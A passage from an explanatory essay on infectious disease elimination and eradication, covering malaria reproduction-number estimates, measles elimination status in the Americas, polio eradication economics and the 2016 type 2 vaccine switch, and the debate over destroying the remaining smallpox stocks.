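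Researchers can also use the formula to estimate Rc from case counts, which helps when malaria is rare and Rc is hard to measure by studying mosquitoes. Rearranging the formula shows that Rc is the share of all cases that people acquired locally. If a country records one local case for every three imported ones, its Rc is about 0.25. The estimate depends on sorting local cases from imported ones correctly. Doctors are more likely to think of malaria when a feverish patient has just come back from the tropics, so local cases may go unrecognised, which would make Rc look lower than it is.

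The figures so far are averages, but the number of cases that follow any one import also depends on chance. Cohen and colleagues assume that the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The chance that an import infects nobody is then e^(−Rc). At an Rc of 0.25 this is 78 per cent, so more than one import in five leads to at least one local case. Under the same assumption, about 2.5 per cent of imports lead to three or more local cases. A country with only ten imports a year would have 30 in three years, and a 54 per cent chance that at least one of them would lead to a cluster large enough to break WHO's certification rule.

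### Malaria in the United States

The United States had about 1,200 imported cases of malaria a year when Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2010. Between 1957 and 2003 it had 63 domestic outbreaks with a total of 156 locally acquired cases, including three in Virginia in 2002 and eight in Florida in 2003. Endemic transmission had stopped, because malaria would have disappeared if nobody had brought it in. But the country still averaged a little over three local cases a year, so it did not meet a literal standard of zero.

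Meeting that standard would have been very difficult. With 1,200 imports a year, Rc would have to be about 0.0006 for the country to have an even chance of going a year without a local case. The three-case rule is easier to meet, but Cohen and colleagues calculate that keeping the yearly risk of breaking it below 25 per cent would still require an Rc of about 0.04. They say this is possible only if nearly every patient gets rapid treatment or stays away from mosquitoes, and they consider it practically impossible where malaria spreads more easily.

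The American Rc appears to be well below 0.04. If roughly 1,200 cases a year were imported in earlier decades, three local cases a year would mean an Rc of around 0.003. At such a low Rc, the model predicts that almost every outbreak would consist of one local case, but the outbreaks averaged about 2.5 cases each. The likely reason is that most people with imported malaria see a doctor quickly or live where there are few suitable mosquitoes, while a few fall ill where malaria can spread. A single national average therefore understates the risk of clusters.

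Cohen and colleagues propose three categories to replace the choice between control and zero. In *controlled low-endemic malaria*, the disease is no longer a major burden but would continue without imported cases. In *controlled non-endemic malaria*, it would die out without imported cases, but there are enough of them that some local transmission is inevitable. For this category, they suggest requiring fewer local cases than imported ones, which means an Rc below 0.5. *Elimination* means that onward transmission is below a threshold at which the risk of malaria becoming re-established is minimal, and that the capacity and commitment exist to keep it there indefinitely.

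The threshold would depend on how many chains of transmission a country's health workers can follow up. If they could manage roughly one a week, and 1,000 infected people arrived each year, the proposal would allow about one local case for every four imported ones. This is much more realistic than requiring no local cases in somewhere like Zanzibar, where estimates of imports ranged from 1,000 to nearly 13,000 a year. A 2009 assessment there found that preventing every local case would be prohibitively expensive, but that stopping endemic transmission while tolerating a few local cases would be far more affordable.

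The disadvantage is that officials have to choose the threshold, and a government that wants good news has a reason to choose a generous one. A country could also rise back above the threshold because malaria got worse in a neighbouring country and more infected people arrived, even if its own health service performed as well as before.

### When transmission cannot be sustained

De Serres and colleagues (2000), in *Epidemiology of transmissible diseases after elimination*, avoid this difficulty by defining elimination as a state in which sustained transmission cannot occur, whatever the number of cases. In the branching process, this means that Rc stays below 1. An infected traveller may still start an outbreak, but the outbreak will die out. They point out that an infectious disease can be totally absent only if the entire population is immune, which they regard as costly and unrealistic.

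Imagine two islands. The first has had no measles for five years, but only because no infected person has visited. Few of its children are vaccinated, and its Rc would be 5. The second had 20 imported cases last year and 30 local ones, which corresponds to an Rc of 0.6. By a literal count of new infections, the first island has eliminated measles and the second has not. The reverse is true under De Serres and colleagues' definition, which is a much better guide to where a family with a newborn should live, because the next infected visitor to the first island could start an epidemic.

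A literal zero has the practical advantage that anyone can understand it and a single local case disproves it. Nobody can observe Rc directly, so a government and its critics could look at the same outbreak and disagree about whether elimination had ended. Elimination defined by Rc can also end unnoticed. If parents stop vaccinating, Rc rises a little with every group of unprotected babies, and the country may have no cases until well after Rc has passed 1.

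For measles, epidemiologists can estimate Rc from immunity. Winter and Moss (2024), in *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication*, give the standard formula:

Rc = R0 × (1 − immune share)

R0, the *basic reproduction number*, is the average number of people whom one case infects in a population with no immunity and no control measures. A common estimate for measles is 12 to 18. Setting Rc to 1 and solving for the immune share gives 1 − 1/R0, which is 92 per cent when R0 is 12 and 94 per cent when it is 18. The familiar target of vaccinating 95 per cent of children comes from this calculation.

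The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which can be badly wrong. In the Netherlands in 1999 and 2000, five cases at a small elementary school set off an outbreak of 2,961, although reported national vaccination coverage was 96 per cent. With 96 per cent of people immune and an R0 of 18, Rc would be 0.72, and five cases should have led to only about 13 more. Unvaccinated people often live near one another and send their children to the same schools, so Rc can be far above 1 in their community even when the national average is below 1.

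Another way to estimate Rc is to use past outbreaks. Blumberg, Enanoria and colleagues did this for the United States from 2001 to 2011 in *Identifying Postelimination Trends for the Introduction and Transmissibility of Measles* (2014), using the number of times measles entered the country and the size of each resulting chain of cases. A rough estimate needs only the share of cases that were imported. An expert panel reviewing the same years found that 40 per cent were, according to Michaud's *Measles Elimination Status* (2026). If the other 60 per cent were local, Rc was about 0.6. The panel also counted 64 outbreaks, a quarter of them with ten or more cases, and still concluded that the country had kept measles eliminated.

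### How long must a disease be absent?

Whichever definition a country uses, someone has to decide when a lack of reports is good enough evidence. Suppose that transmission is continuing and that surveillance has a probability *p* of detecting it in any one year. The chance of missing it that year is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent, the chance of missing it for *n* years in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

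With a *p* of 0.7, the chance of missing it for three years is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. A fourth year brings that chance below 1 per cent. If *p* is only 0.3, getting below 1 per cent takes 13 years, so better surveillance can shorten a country's wait by years.

The independence assumption is weak because surveillance tends to miss the same places every year. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the remaining transmission is in a war zone that no health worker can enter, and that *p* is high enough everywhere else to bring the average to 0.7. The chance of missing transmission for three years is then 11 per cent, about four times the earlier answer. It never falls below 10 per cent, however many years pass, because more reports from the accessible districts provide no information about the war zone.

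The 2.7 per cent is the chance of detecting nothing for three years if transmission is continuing, not the chance that transmission is continuing after three years without a detection. The second probability also depends on how likely continuing transmission seemed at the start. If experts had thought it 50 per cent likely, three years without a detection should lower their estimate to 2.6 per cent. If they had been 90 per cent sure that the disease was still spreading, their estimate should fall to about 20 per cent.

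Polio is particularly hard to rule out. Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, point out that most infections are silent and that vaccination lengthens the time between cases of paralysis, so the time since the last case becomes harder to interpret as eradication gets closer. Suppose that one infection in 200 causes paralysis and that doctors recognise every paralysed child. In a country with 1,000 infections a year, there is a 0.7 per cent chance of a year without a paralysed child. If vaccination reduces infections to 100 a year, this chance rises to 61 per cent, and the chance of three such years in a row is 22 per cent. A year without a paralysed child is then much weaker evidence that the virus is gone. Laboratories can partly make up for this by testing sewage for the virus, which does not depend on anyone falling ill.

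At the start of the 2000s, the commission responsible for certifying polio eradication planned to wait until nobody had found wild virus anywhere for at least three years before declaring polio eradicated. It also required laboratories to secure their stocks of the virus. Whether three years is long enough depends on how well doctors and laboratories look for the virus.

Certifiers have to assess surveillance as well as its results. CDC's *Chapter 18*, on surveillance indicators, traces the methods for doing so to work that the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) began in 1988. One useful check for measles is the number of patients with fever and a rash who were tested and found to have something else. Other illnesses cause rashes too, so a district that reports no measles and no such patients has probably not been looking for measles.

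### Measles in the Americas

PAHO's rule for measles lies between a literal zero and an estimate of Rc. A country has eliminated measles once it has gone at least 12 months without endemic transmission and has surveillance good enough to show this. According to PAHO's *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, the country must also document high vaccination coverage and an effective response to outbreaks. It loses the status if a single chain of transmission continues for 12 months or more. An independent expert commission reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and PAHO's director decides.

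Under this rule, a country can have many outbreaks and imported cases without losing its status. In late 2018 travellers brought measles to New York, where it spread widely in close-knit communities with low vaccination rates. Officials declared an emergency, made vaccination compulsory and fined people who refused it. Rc must have been above 1 in those communities for a while, but the United States kept its status because no chain lasted a year.

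The commission therefore has to work out whether a year of cases comes from one long chain or several short ones. Laboratories compare the genotype and lineage of the virus in different patients. If the lineages differ, travellers must have brought measles in more than once. Matching lineages are weaker evidence of a single chain, because two travellers from the same outbreak abroad could bring in the same lineage. Investigators also need to trace who infected whom, and some countries also sequence the virus's complete genome, which can show finer differences.

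A year-long limit works reasonably well as a test of whether Rc is below 1. Measles takes roughly two weeks to pass from one person to the next, so a year allows about 26 rounds of transmission. If a country started with 100 infections and an Rc of 0.6, practically none would be left after a year. With an Rc of 0.9, six or seven would be left, and the country could lose its status even though the outbreak was dying out. The rule is least reliable when Rc is close to 1, but such a country is not very safe anyway.

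The Americas adopted the goal of eliminating measles in 1994 and had their last endemic case of that era in Venezuela in 2002. In 2016 they became the first WHO region officially recognised as having eliminated measles. Six countries in the region have since lost their elimination status, and two of those have regained it.

| Country | Lost its status | Regained it |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 2018 | 2023 |
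| Brazil | 2019 | November 2024 |
| Canada | November 2025 | Not yet |
| Bolivia | November 2026 | Not yet |
| Mexico | November 2026 | Not yet |
| United States | November 2026 | Not yet |

The region counts as free of endemic measles only if every country in it does. Brazil's recovery allowed PAHO to restore that status in 2024, but the status lasted only about a year. An outbreak that began in New Brunswick, Canada, in October 2024 spread to several other provinces and caused more than 5,000 confirmed cases within a year. On 10 November 2025, PAHO (2025) announced that the virus had circulated in Canada for at least 12 months and that the Americas had therefore lost their measles-free status. The region has not regained it.

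The United States had held its elimination status since 2000, usually with fewer than 200 cases a year. PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) dates the American outbreak from 20 January 2025 and the Mexican one from 1 February. PAHO initially invited both countries to a review scheduled for April 2026. In March it postponed the review to the commission's regular meeting in November, as it explained in *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026). The commission met from 10 to 13 November and found that the same lineage had circulated without interruption for at least 12 months in the United States, Mexico and Bolivia, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). PAHO (2026) confirmed on 17 November that all three had lost their status. Counting from 20 January 2025, the United States stopped meeting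 the definition of elimination in January 2026 but officially kept its status for almost ten more months.

By 12 November the United States had confirmed 5,412 cases in 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) also reports CDC figures showing that vaccination coverage among kindergarten children fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26. If R0 is 12, two doses protect 97 per cent of those who get them, and the whole population has the same coverage as these children, that fall would raise Rc from 0.92 to 1.24. With Idaho's coverage of 75.2 per cent, Rc would be about 3.2. These estimates are crude because adults have a different history of vaccination and infection, but they show how a fall of less than three percentage points could push a country's Rc above 1.

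The loss carries no formal penalty. CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* quotes Erica Schwartz, the CDC director, as saying, "The measles elimination designation is not what protects Americans, vaccination does." She is right about the designation, but PAHO withdrew it because too few people were vaccinated to stop the virus. The same article quotes Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease expert at Johns Hopkins, as saying that the country has "lost the ability to control measles". In the Dahlem terms, it has certainly lost elimination of infection. Whether it has also lost control depends on how much measles American health officials are prepared to accept.

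To regain its status, a country has to submit a plan for correcting the problem and then show that it has gone 12 months without endemic transmission. Even if the last endemic case in the United States had occurred on the day of the announcement, the country could not regain its status until November 2027. Brazil had its last endemic case in June 2022 and needed more than two years to get its status back. Canada declared its outbreak over on 19 October 2026, but it must also go 12 months without transmission before the commission can recommend restoring its status.

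## When can control measures stop?

A country must keep up its control measures under every goal below eradication on the Dahlem list. Dowdle writes that after eradication, "intervention measures are no longer needed". A country may have no patients after either elimination or eradication, but after elimination it must keep paying for control measures.

### Smallpox after 1977

Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, fell ill with smallpox in October 1977 and recovered. Nobody has caught the disease naturally since. Search teams spent two more years looking for cases, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox. Within a few years every country had ended routine vaccination, and some had done so before the declaration. The United States ended routine childhood vaccination in 1972, because by then an American child was more likely to die of the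 vaccine than of smallpox. The vaccine contains a live virus related to smallpox and kills about one in a million of the people who receive it for the first time.

*Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) puts the cost of the 1967–1979 campaign at 298 million dollars, of which international donors paid 98 million. It gives a benefit of 159 dollars for every dollar spent, or 483 for every dollar from donors. Both ratios imply benefits of about 47 billion dollars. The donors' ratio is higher only because it excludes what the affected countries spent.

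Some work on smallpox continued after 1980, though it cost far less than vaccinating every child. The commission that certified eradication advised WHO to keep enough vaccine for 200 million people and to go on investigating rumours of smallpox. Scientists who handled related viruses still needed vaccination, and some armies still vaccinated their soldiers. Smallpox therefore fits the Dahlem definition only if "intervention measures" means measures that interrupt transmission, not precautions against the disease's return.

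Stopping can be risky even when a disease seems to have gone. Blood tests for rinderpest, a cattle plague and the only other disease people have eradicated, could not show whether an animal's antibodies came from infection or from the vaccine, so vets had to stop vaccinating before they could find out whether the virus was still there. Klepac and colleagues report that rinderpest came back after vaccination ended too early, and that the campaign against yaws failed after health workers stopped mass penicillin treatment too soon. Officials declared rinderpest eradicated almost a decade after the last detected case.

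### What is the right to stop worth?

Suppose that controlling a disease costs *c* a year for ever. Economists usually give less weight to costs that fall further in the future, and the *discount rate*, *r*, is the rate at which the weight falls each year. The total cost in today's money, known as the *present value*, is

c/(1 + r) + c/(1 + r)² + c/(1 + r)³ + … = c/r

If control costs *c* a year, a fund of *c/r* that earns interest at the discount rate *r* could pay for it forever without shrinking, because the fund would earn exactly *c* a year. If control costs 100 million dollars a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the fund would need 3.33 billion dollars.

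Now suppose that a government could attempt eradication, with a probability *q* of success. If the attempt succeeds, only a residual cost of *s* a year remains, for things like vaccine reserves, and the government saves c − s every year. If it fails, the government goes back to paying *c*. Assuming that success would come at once, the expected saving is

q(c − s)/r

This is the most the attempt could cost, on top of what control would have cost anyway, without losing money on average. With *c* at 100 million dollars, *s* at 10 million, *r* at 3 per cent and *q* at 0.6, it comes to 1.8 billion dollars. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real disease. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, which the table varies one at a time.

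| Assumption changed | Most the attempt could cost beyond control |
|---|---|
| None | $1.80 billion |
| Probability of success is 0.3 | $0.90 billion |
| Discount rate is 5 per cent | $1.08 billion |
| Discount rate is 1 per cent | $5.40 billion |
| Success takes 10 years | $1.34 billion |
| Success takes 38 years | $0.59 billion |

By 2026, the campaign against polio had been running for 38 years. The discount rate matters even more than the length of a campaign. At a rate of zero, savings that continue for ever have no upper limit, which is why Klepac and colleagues can call the returns on eradication "potentially infinite". But any chance of success, however small, would then justify any finite expense, which is a good reason to distrust a rate of zero.

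The formula includes only a health service's spending. It leaves out the people who would still fall ill or die if the disease were only controlled, and including them would usually strengthen the case for eradication. It also leaves out the damage from a failed attempt, such as lost credibility, and the work the same nurses could have done on other diseases. It assumes that the probability of success is fixed, although more spending should raise it.

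The formula also doesn't show who pays. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) points out that a disease can be eradicated only if it is eliminated everywhere. A rich country's savings therefore depend on work in countries that may have more urgent problems. According to Klepac and colleagues, India spent about 2.5 billion dollars to get rid of polio, although polio had not originally been a priority there. Critics argue that some of this money could have gone to clean water and sanitation, which would have prevented many other infections too.

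### The dispute over polio

The World Health Assembly resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. Wild poliovirus was still endemic in 20 countries in 2000 and in six in 2003, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025). Eliminating it from those six proved much harder.

*Is Polio Eradication Realistic?* (Arita, Nakane and Fenner, 2006) proposed giving up eradication and aiming for effective control. Its doubts were hard to dismiss because Arita and Fenner had both held leading roles in the eradication of smallpox. Polio is harder to find than smallpox because many infections cause no symptoms, and the live vaccine can itself start outbreaks.

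Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens replied in 2007 with a modelling study, *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis*. They estimated that relying on routine vaccination alone would cost more than 3.5 billion dollars over 20 years and leave about 200,000 people paralysed every year in low-income countries. Limiting paralysis to about 1,500 people a year would cost around 10 billion dollars. In their model, eradication led to fewer cases and lower total costs than control, even if completing it took several billion dollars more. They also found that small cuts in vaccination could cause large outbreaks, so a campaign with wavering support would cost more in the end and still fail.

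The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because their main claims could both be true. In terms of the formula, Arita and his colleagues thought that *q* was low, because they doubted that eradication was technically achievable. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens assumed that it was achievable and showed that *c* was high.

Later events support each side in part. India and Nigeria were two of the hardest places to stop polio in 2006, yet India had its last case of wild polio in 2011 and Nigeria in 2016. This is good evidence that health workers can stop polio in very difficult conditions. But the wild virus has continued to circulate in Afghanistan and Pakistan. It paralysed 334 people there in 2014 and only five in 2021, but the number had risen again by 2024.

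| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026, to late October or early November | 42 | 9 | 51 |

The Afghan figure for 2026 comes from VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). In September 2024 the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination, so parents now have to bring their children to a mosque or another vaccination site. The figure for Pakistan comes from Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026). Sewage tests show more of the virus's spread than case counts do. In 2024 the two countries had 99 cases between them, but laboratories found the wild virus in 741 sewage samples, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025).

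The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership behind the campaign, planned to stop wild transmission by June 2026 and missed that date. The target for certifying eradication is still 2027. Even if the last infection had occurred in November 2026, that would leave little more than a year to search for hidden transmission, instead of the three years that the certifying commission once planned.

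Money is also running short. In its action plan for 2026, GPEI (2025) cut the year's budget from 1.132 billion dollars to 786 million and reported a gap of 1.7 billion in funding for its 2022–2029 strategy. The British government has since decided to end its direct contribution. In *World Polio Day*, Levin (2026) reports that doctors warn this will weaken the campaign while laboratories are detecting the virus more often in sewers.

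These cuts look much like the wavering support that Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens warned about. Klepac and colleagues explain that support tends to waver late in a campaign because the cost per case rises as cases become rarer and harder to reach, and because donors and parents lose interest in a disease they no longer see. Cutting back can be expensive. From 2003 to 2009, outbreaks of imported polio in African countries that had got rid of the wild virus cost 850 million dollars.

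Donors have paid for eradication, but so far their money has bought excellent control of the wild virus. There are far fewer cases than the 1,500 a year in the 2007 estimate, but countries still can't stop vaccinating.

### The withdrawal of the type 2 vaccine

Poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one gives little protection against the others. Wild type 2 virus was last detected in 1999, in India, and the certifying commission declared it eradicated in 2015. People still needed vaccination against type 2 after that. When health services tried to withdraw one of the vaccines against it in 2016, the results were very bad.

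The oral vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus, which multiplies in a child's gut and can spread to other people. This is usually harmless, but where few people are immune, the virus can circulate long enough to lose the mutations that weakened it. Its descendants, called *circulating vaccine-derived polioviruses*, then paralyse people as often as wild poliovirus does. The injected vaccine contains only killed virus, so it cannot start such an outbreak, but it is worse at stopping one.

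Once wild type 2 poliovirus had gone, the live vaccine was the only source of type 2 polio. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) reports that circulating vaccine-derived viruses had paralysed 686 people since 2006, with type 2 responsible for more than 97 per cent of these cases. The vaccine also occasionally paralysed a child who received it. Its type 2 component therefore seemed to be doing more harm than good.

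Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the oral polio vaccine against all three types of poliovirus with one against types 1 and 3. Health workers were supposed to destroy the old stock. As a precaution, countries that had relied on the oral vaccine had to add at least one dose of the injected vaccine, which protects against all three types, but supplies ran short. Planners expected some type 2 outbreaks and kept a reserve of live type 2 vaccine to stop them. According to *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* (Alleman, Jorba and colleagues, 2020), the number of outbreaks was forecast to fall towards zero within four years.

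For two years the results were promising. In *Study shows "the switch" was a success, but challenges remain*, Sutter praised the switch as the largest and fastest vaccine rollout in history. GPEI later commissioned him and a colleague to evaluate it, and *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) concluded that "the switch was a failure". A draft had called it "an unqualified failure", according to *'Unqualified failure' in polio vaccine policy left thousands of kids paralyzed* (Roberts).

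The number of people paralysed rose from 84 in seven countries in the third year to 544 in 21 countries in the fourth, and passed 1,000 in the fifth. By April 2024 the type 2 outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent more than 1.8 billion dollars responding to them. From January 2010 to April 2016 there were 318 cases in 15 countries. The number of cases per year was about eight times higher in the later period. Molodecky and Sutter describe the increase as tenfold because they compare the totals, and the later period is longer.

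Type 2 poliovirus paralyses only about one infected person in 2,000, so 3,300 cases of paralysis suggest well over six million infections. Vaccination against type 2 had prevented most such chains of transmission from starting, but children born after April 2016 no longer received the live type 2 vaccine.

Molodecky and Sutter blame the programme's failure to stop outbreaks more than the decision to change the vaccine. In the fourth year, 42 per cent of detections came from areas that recent vaccination campaigns in the same country had missed. For 44 per cent, the next campaign came more than three months after headquarters learned of the virus. Health workers had to fight type 2 outbreaks with live type 2 vaccine, which could start new ones, and the delays made this problem worse. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 26 separate emergences of type 2 virus in eight years, and vaccine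 used inside the country caused 22 of them. Pakistan showed that the cycle can be broken by stopping its type 2 outbreaks twice with large, repeated campaigns.

GPEI's reply, *OPV Cessation*, accepts there were shortcomings but defends the decision as based on the best evidence available in 2016. It explains that immunity in some places was lower than estimated, and reports that cases fell by about 60 per cent between 2020 and 2023. Since 2021 health workers have had a more stable type 2 vaccine that is less likely to start new outbreaks.

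A fair assessment also counts the children whom the old vaccine would have paralysed directly if countries had kept it. Molodecky and Sutter estimate 200 to 400 such cases a year for the three-type vaccine, and GPEI attributes up to 38 per cent of them to type 2. Using the highest figures, the withdrawal prevented about 150 cases a year, or 1,200 over eight years. Outbreaks caused 3,300 cases in that time, compared with about 400 if they had continued at their earlier rate. By this rough calculation, the withdrawal still left at least 1,700 more children paralysed than keeping the old vaccine would have.

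### Which virus had reached zero?

In 2015 the commission declared only *wild* type 2 poliovirus eradicated. New infections with it had stopped everywhere and have not resumed. But health workers were still vaccinating millions of children with live type 2 virus, and some descendants of that virus were spreading. If the pathogen in the Dahlem definition is type 2 poliovirus of any origin, new infections had never reached zero, and the world had not eradicated it.

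The Dahlem definition requires people to name a specific pathogen, but it does not tell them how broadly to define it. Its final clause, that control measures are no longer needed, is a useful check on that choice. People still needed protection against type 2 polio after wild type 2 was eradicated, so counting only the wild virus was a poor guide to when vaccination could stop. Molodecky and Sutter use a broader definition, writing that eradicating polio means removing poliovirus from populations everywhere, including the strains in the vaccine.

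Smallpox eradication did not have this problem, because the smallpox vaccine contains a different virus that could not have turned into smallpox. Ending vaccination did leave people without immunity. With polio, the most effective control measure was the live vaccine, which kept the pathogen in circulation. Health services therefore had to withdraw the vaccine to finish eradication, but they could not do so safely while viruses descended from it were still spreading.

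GPEI still intends to end all use of the oral vaccine once wild polio is eradicated. Before that happens, Molodecky and Sutter want proof that no vaccine-derived outbreak of any type has lasted more than six months. They also suggest withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. Type 1 paralyses about one infected person in 200, so if its withdrawal failed as the 2016 withdrawal did, it could paralyse ten times as many children for the same number of infections. In 2024, Molodecky and Sutter thought meeting the conditions would take at least five years.

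### Smallpox after the anthrax letters

Fear of a deliberate attack led the United States to vaccinate people against smallpox after the disease had been eradicated. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The attack made clear that someone was willing to use a pathogen as a weapon, and smallpox would be a much more dangerous one because, unlike anthrax, it normally spreads from person to person. The American government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population. In December 2002, 25 years after the last natural case, President George W. Bush announced that soldiers would have to be vaccinated and that health workers could volunteer.

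Eradication had made a smallpox attack more dangerous. Most Americans born after 1972 had never been vaccinated, and older people's protection had faded. Each year without vaccination saves health services money but adds to the number of people the disease could infect if it came back.

The Dahlem clause is defensible if "measures" means only those that interrupt transmission. In 2002 there was no smallpox transmission to interrupt, and the vaccine was a defence against people who might obtain the virus from a laboratory or make it. But a health minister who reads that measures are "no longer needed" will probably miss this distinction, and the Frankfurt forum's 2010 rewording partly reflected the same concern. A more careful clause would say that routine measures can stop for as long as nobody reintroduces the pathogen.

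The danger of deliberate release also changes the arithmetic. Larger vaccine reserves increase the residual cost *s*. In the earlier illustration, raising it from 10 million dollars a year to 40 million would reduce the value of the attempt from 1.8 billion to 1.2 billion. If there is also a probability *h* each year that the disease returns for good and the government has to resume control, the expected saving becomes

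q(c − s)(1 − h)/(r + h)

With the original figures and an *h* of 1 per cent, the attempt is worth about 1.34 billion dollars, a quarter less than before. That does not include the cost of the outbreak.

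## Can a pathogen be made extinct, and would that be final?

The American government vaccinated soldiers against smallpox in 2002 because the virus still existed. Two laboratories keep it in freezers, so smallpox is eradicated but not extinct.

### The two smallpox collections

In the mid-1970s more than 70 laboratories had variola, the virus that causes smallpox. WHO persuaded most of them to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by 1984 only two official collections remained. One is at CDC in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when the Russian authorities moved it to VECTOR, a state virology centre in Siberia, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). CIDRAP's *Wide range of smallpox research efforts cited in WHO decision* puts the American collection at 451 isolates (virus samples from different patients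 and places). The Russian collection has about 120, including 50 strains that the Americans did not have.

Scientists may work with the live virus only in the maximum-containment laboratories at these two sites, and only with WHO's permission. WHO is supposed to inspect both sites every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains most of the gap. In September 2019, a gas cylinder exploded during repairs at VECTOR and injured a worker. Officials said the room contained no biological material, but an inspection soon afterwards would have been useful.

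WHO inspectors returned to VECTOR in November 2025 and visited CDC in the spring of 2026. WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing at CDC that needed immediate correction. The United States let them in even though CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) had announced three months earlier that the country was no longer a member of WHO.

### The postponed destruction

According to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*, the stocks were first due for disposal in 1993. In 1996 the World Health Assembly decided that the two laboratories should destroy them in June 1999. It has postponed the destruction ever since.

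| Year | What the World Health Assembly did |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Set June 1999 as the date for destruction |
| 1999 | Allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, to finish their research |
| 2002 | Allowed further research, with no fixed date for destruction |
| 2007 | Asked for a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, and put off the choice of a date to 2014 |
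| 2014 | Set no date |
| 2016 | Agreed to discuss the question in 2019 |
| 2019 | Set no date |
| 2024 | Endorsed keeping the virus, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

The 2011 decision was a compromise. The United States had wanted permission to keep the virus for longer, and *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction* (Lim, 2011) describes the outcome as a defeat for the Americans. The Assembly said that members should agree on a date for destroying the stocks once crucial research allowed it. This condition makes postponement easy, because researchers can nearly always think of another useful study.

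Experts currently advise keeping the virus. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* reports this as the committee's consensus, on the grounds that research can improve preparation for smallpox and help against mpox, a related disease. If the American withdrawal from WHO lasts, the United States, one of the two governments that hold the virus, will have no vote at the next review.

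### Should the stocks be destroyed?

The main argument for keeping the virus is that researchers need it. No one has smallpox, so doctors cannot test a new drug on patients, and scientists argue that they need the live virus to find out whether the drug would work. At a WHO meeting in January 2024, the American delegate said the stocks should be destroyed only when the world could respond strongly to an outbreak and no longer needed them to develop countermeasures. The Russian delegate wanted more antiviral drugs that work in different ways. Both speeches are in WHO's *Provisional Summary Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2024).

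Opponents reply that the essential research is finished. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, cites a review that WHO commissioned in 2010, which concluded that the stocks served no essential public-health purpose. Scientists already have the virus's full genome sequence, and manufacturers can make the vaccine without smallpox virus. The People's Health Movement complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of approved projects was growing when it should have been falling towards zero.

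The advisory committee's views in 2018 partly supported both sides. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most members thought that developing safer vaccines did not require the live virus, beyond studies already approved. They were divided over whether diagnostic tests required it. Most thought antiviral research still did, and they particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which the American regulator had approved that July. The regulator approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. This weakened one of the committee's main reasons for keeping the live virus, although two drugs may not be enough if the virus becomes resistant or one of them works badly in people.

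The worldwide mpox outbreak then changed the politics. A senior WHO official told the 2024 meeting that in 2019, before the outbreak, WHO had been under pressure to cut back its work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox. Vaccines developed for smallpox had since proved useful against mpox. Their usefulness is a good argument for research on the whole family, but a weaker one for keeping smallpox virus, since scientists can study mpox with the mpox virus itself. Switzerland asked for the two subjects to be discussed separately in future.

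The main argument for destroying the stocks is that nobody can steal or accidentally release a virus that no longer exists. The danger is also shared unequally, because two governments keep the virus while people everywhere lack immunity. Thailand, which wants the stocks destroyed, proposed at the 2024 meeting that the countries that want to keep them should pay for new vaccines and treatments for developing countries.

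Destroying the official stocks of smallpox virus would not remove the danger, because someone else may have the virus or be able to make it. This is the usual argument against destroying them, and it is a strong reason to keep vaccine ready. In 2019 WHO estimated that the world had 600 to 700 million doses. But the vaccine contains a different virus, so keeping it ready does not require smallpox virus. The risk justifies keeping smallpox virus only if experiments with it still improve the response to an outbreak. The best evidence that they do concerns antiviral drugs, so the case for keeping the virus is narrower than it was in 1999.

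### What a surviving stock can do

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that was studying the virus. She died in September. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived. Health workers stopped the outbreak by vaccinating and isolating contacts. Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, took his own life while the outbreak was under investigation.

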